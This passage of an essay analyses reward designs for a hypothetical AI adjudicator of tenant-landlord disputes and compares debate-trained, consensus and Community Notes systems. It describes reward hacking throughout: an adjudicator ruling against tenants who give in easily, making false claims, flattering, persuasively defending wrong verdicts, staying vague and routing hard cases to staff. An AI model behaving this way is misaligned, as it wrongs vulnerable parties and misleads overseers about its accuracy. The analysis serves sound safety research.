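The adjudicator gets more reward by always ruling against the tenant, even though this makes it wrong in half its cases. A wrong verdict gets more reward than a right one whenever the party it goes against accepts wrong orders more often than the other party accepts right ones. This wasn't the case before training, when tenants accepted only 10% of wrong orders and landlords accepted 20% of right ones. As the adjudicator gets better at persuading tenants, it gets more reward for ruling against them.

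Tenants might accept a ruling against them because they trust computers, don't read the language well, or have no time to argue. An adjudicator rewarded for the loser's acceptance could learn to rule against such tenants simply because people who write short, hesitant statements usually accept what they get. A test with the parties swapped could reveal this bias, and settling the verdict before rewarding the letter that explains it would remove the incentive.

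### Four possible rewards

A developer can try to avoid these problems by changing what earns the reward:

| Reward | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The losing party's assent | Letters that ignore the loser's concerns | False claims, flattery, persuasive defences of wrong verdicts, and ruling against whoever gives in |
| Assent, but only if the verdict passes a separate correctness check | Changing the verdict to win assent | Misleading reasons for right verdicts, and persuasive skill that carries over to wrong ones |
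| The lowest assent among all the parties | Pleasing one party at the other's expense | Splitting the difference, vague wording, and vetoes by people who reject everything |
| Whether the reasons survive an opposing critic | Mistakes and omissions that the critic can expose | Mistakes the critic shares, quibbling, and tricks that fool the judge |

A correctness check requires training cases with known answers. If the check is reliable, the adjudicator can't gain by changing the verdict to please the tenant or by ruling against whichever party is more likely to give in, but it can still earn reward by making the false claim about other adjudicators. It also keeps its persuasive skills after training. When it makes a mistake in a live case, it may defend the mistake just as persuasively, so the rate at which losing parties accept wrong orders could still rise to 70%, even though no wrong order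 earned a reward in training.

Kirchner and colleagues found that a reward with this kind of check worked less well than one that also penalised any solution the verifier found less convincing than average, correct or not. They suspect that under the first reward, the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the maths. Under the second, the helpful role became substantially more accurate, and people with 45 seconds per solution could still judge its work as well as they could before training.

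A model trained only for correct answers was even more accurate, but its solutions became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy a model gives up for readability a "legibility tax". They suggest that a developer might avoid much of it by having one model find the answer and another write it up for people. This division would suit an adjudicator that settles its verdict before writing the explanation.

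Rewarding the lowest assent protects the landlord from an adjudicator that only wants to please the tenant, but it can still lead to the wrong sum. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Order | Tenant's assent | Landlord's assent | Reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $300 | 90% | 15% | 0.15 |
| $500 | 55% | 50% | 0.50 |
| $600 | 40% | 65% | 0.40 |
| $900 | 5% | 98% | 0.05 |

The tenant owes $600, but an order for $500 gets the highest reward. If the landlord were more stubborn, a larger order would get the highest reward, so this reward still favours whoever gives in less. A tenant who rejects everything can also still veto every letter.

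The adjudicator could also avoid upsetting either party by being vague. A developer can discourage this by giving unhelpful answers no reward. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses such a rule for answers on political topics. AI judges score each answer for balance and helpfulness, and an unhelpful answer earns nothing however balanced it is. The trained model beat every leading model in the comparison on both balanced framing and consistent helpfulness. In a carpet dispute, a clear and correct sum matters more than balance, but the same rule could deny any reward to a letter that doesn't state what the tenant owes.

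For a reward based on surviving objections, the best early example comes from medicine. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained a system to choose doses of two treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the records of 18,585 patients. Two AI agents debated its choice against an alternative by taking turns to cite facts about the patient, six in all. A judge model saw only those facts and decided which treatment they supported better. The training reward combined the result with how the patient did:

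reward = (1 − λ) × outcome reward + λ × debate reward

The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the debate doesn't count, and at 1 nothing else does.

An agent trained without an opponent chose evidence that held up poorly when challenged. When an adversary could reply in favor of the other treatment, the judge picked the treatment the doctor had given only 38% of the time, compared with about 85% for agents trained in debate. This is a good argument for rewarding reasons that withstand objections over reasons that sound convincing on first reading. But the judge model had learned from data that assumed the doctor was always right, and nobody asked patients what they thought. In later debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the critic also learned to raise trivial objections.

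The safest approach is probably to train the carpet adjudicator on correct verdicts and on reasons that hold up against a critic, and to leave the losing party's agreement out of the reward. Comparing losing parties' agreement with right and wrong verdicts then remains a useful test, because the adjudicator wasn't trained to win their agreement.

### Systems that reward agreement across viewpoints

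Some AI systems, such as the Habermas Machine that Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, are already designed to write statements that a divided group can endorse. In the Habermas Machine, one language model drafts statements from the participants' opinions, and another predicts how strongly people will endorse them. The participants then criticise a draft and the system revises it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, which took account of dissenting opinions as well as the majority's. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that the machine also received better ratings than human mediators in a large UK study.

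The Habermas Machine has an easier task than the adjudicator because it can keep changing the statement until people agree, and nobody has to pay $600. It doesn't inform the participants, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so a group that shares a mistake may endorse it. One critic, Volpe, argues that Habermas himself didn't think a discussion should aim at consensus.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that such a system could instead report what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, much as Jiang and colleagues' advisers looked for the crux of a dispute. An adjudicator could usefully do this before deciding.

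Community Notes, on the social network X, works on a much larger scale. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that the algorithm uses to predict each rating. In words, it is:

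rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint, and X publishes notes whose own score is at least 0.4. Suppose 80 of 100 raters lean right, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 lean left, with a viewpoint of −1. All the right-leaning raters and none of the left-leaning ones find one note helpful, while 80% of each group find another helpful. Both notes get 80 helpful votes. If the overall average is 0.3 and all the raters are equally generous, the first note has a slant of 0.5 and a score of 0.2. The second has no slant and a score of 0.5, so X publishes only the second.

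This example leaves out a penalty that lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) compares the penalty to starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only because of their score, about a third would pass if they kept receiving ratings of the same quality. The system therefore withholds many notes that people on both sides would probably accept.

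Li, De and colleagues proposed training language models on these ratings. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a note and score the note based on those predictions. They warned that a language model might learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, or bland ones that offend nobody.

Models can already write for a divided audience fairly well without such training. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months, using instructions and web searches rather than such training. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and right-leaning raters scored them about 0.01 higher. The advantage shrank among raters with more extreme views, who may be the study's closest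 equivalent to a losing party.

SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, has since trained a model to write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which uses a version of Grok with extra training on what people had previously found helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published. It is probably the closest system in wide use to one trained on acceptance by people who disagree. But the evaluation covers ratings, speed and coverage, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether training made the notes more truthful or only more acceptable. The paper cites a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study was done before the programme had AI writers.

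The Community Writer also chooses its cases. A separate model predicts which posts will probably get a published note, and it passed only 17.1% of the posts in the largest feed. This saves volunteers' time, but it also removes some posts on which people had written successful notes. The feed contained 73.4% of such posts, and only 55.8% remained after the filter. An adjudicator rewarded for assent could similarly refer argumentative tenants to human staff and handle the docile ones itself.

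Rewards can distort the judges as well as the writers. From September 2022, volunteers on Community Notes could gain or lose privileges depending on whether their ratings matched the eventual result. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters with minority viewpoints then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's agreement with a note's slant and the rating they gave fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers think minority raters had started to anticipate the majority's verdict. The platform also changed owners that October, so the new rule may not be the only cause. Still, an operator who drops testers for refusing too many verdicts could easily teach the rest to accept verdicts.

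On X, the losing party is the person whose post receives the note, and the algorithm gives their opinion no special weight. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which notes roughly doubled the odds that people deleted their misleading posts, but some of those people may have complied out of embarrassment rather than agreement. The Community Writer therefore doesn't train on whether the losing party agrees, and no published study appears to have trained any other model this way.
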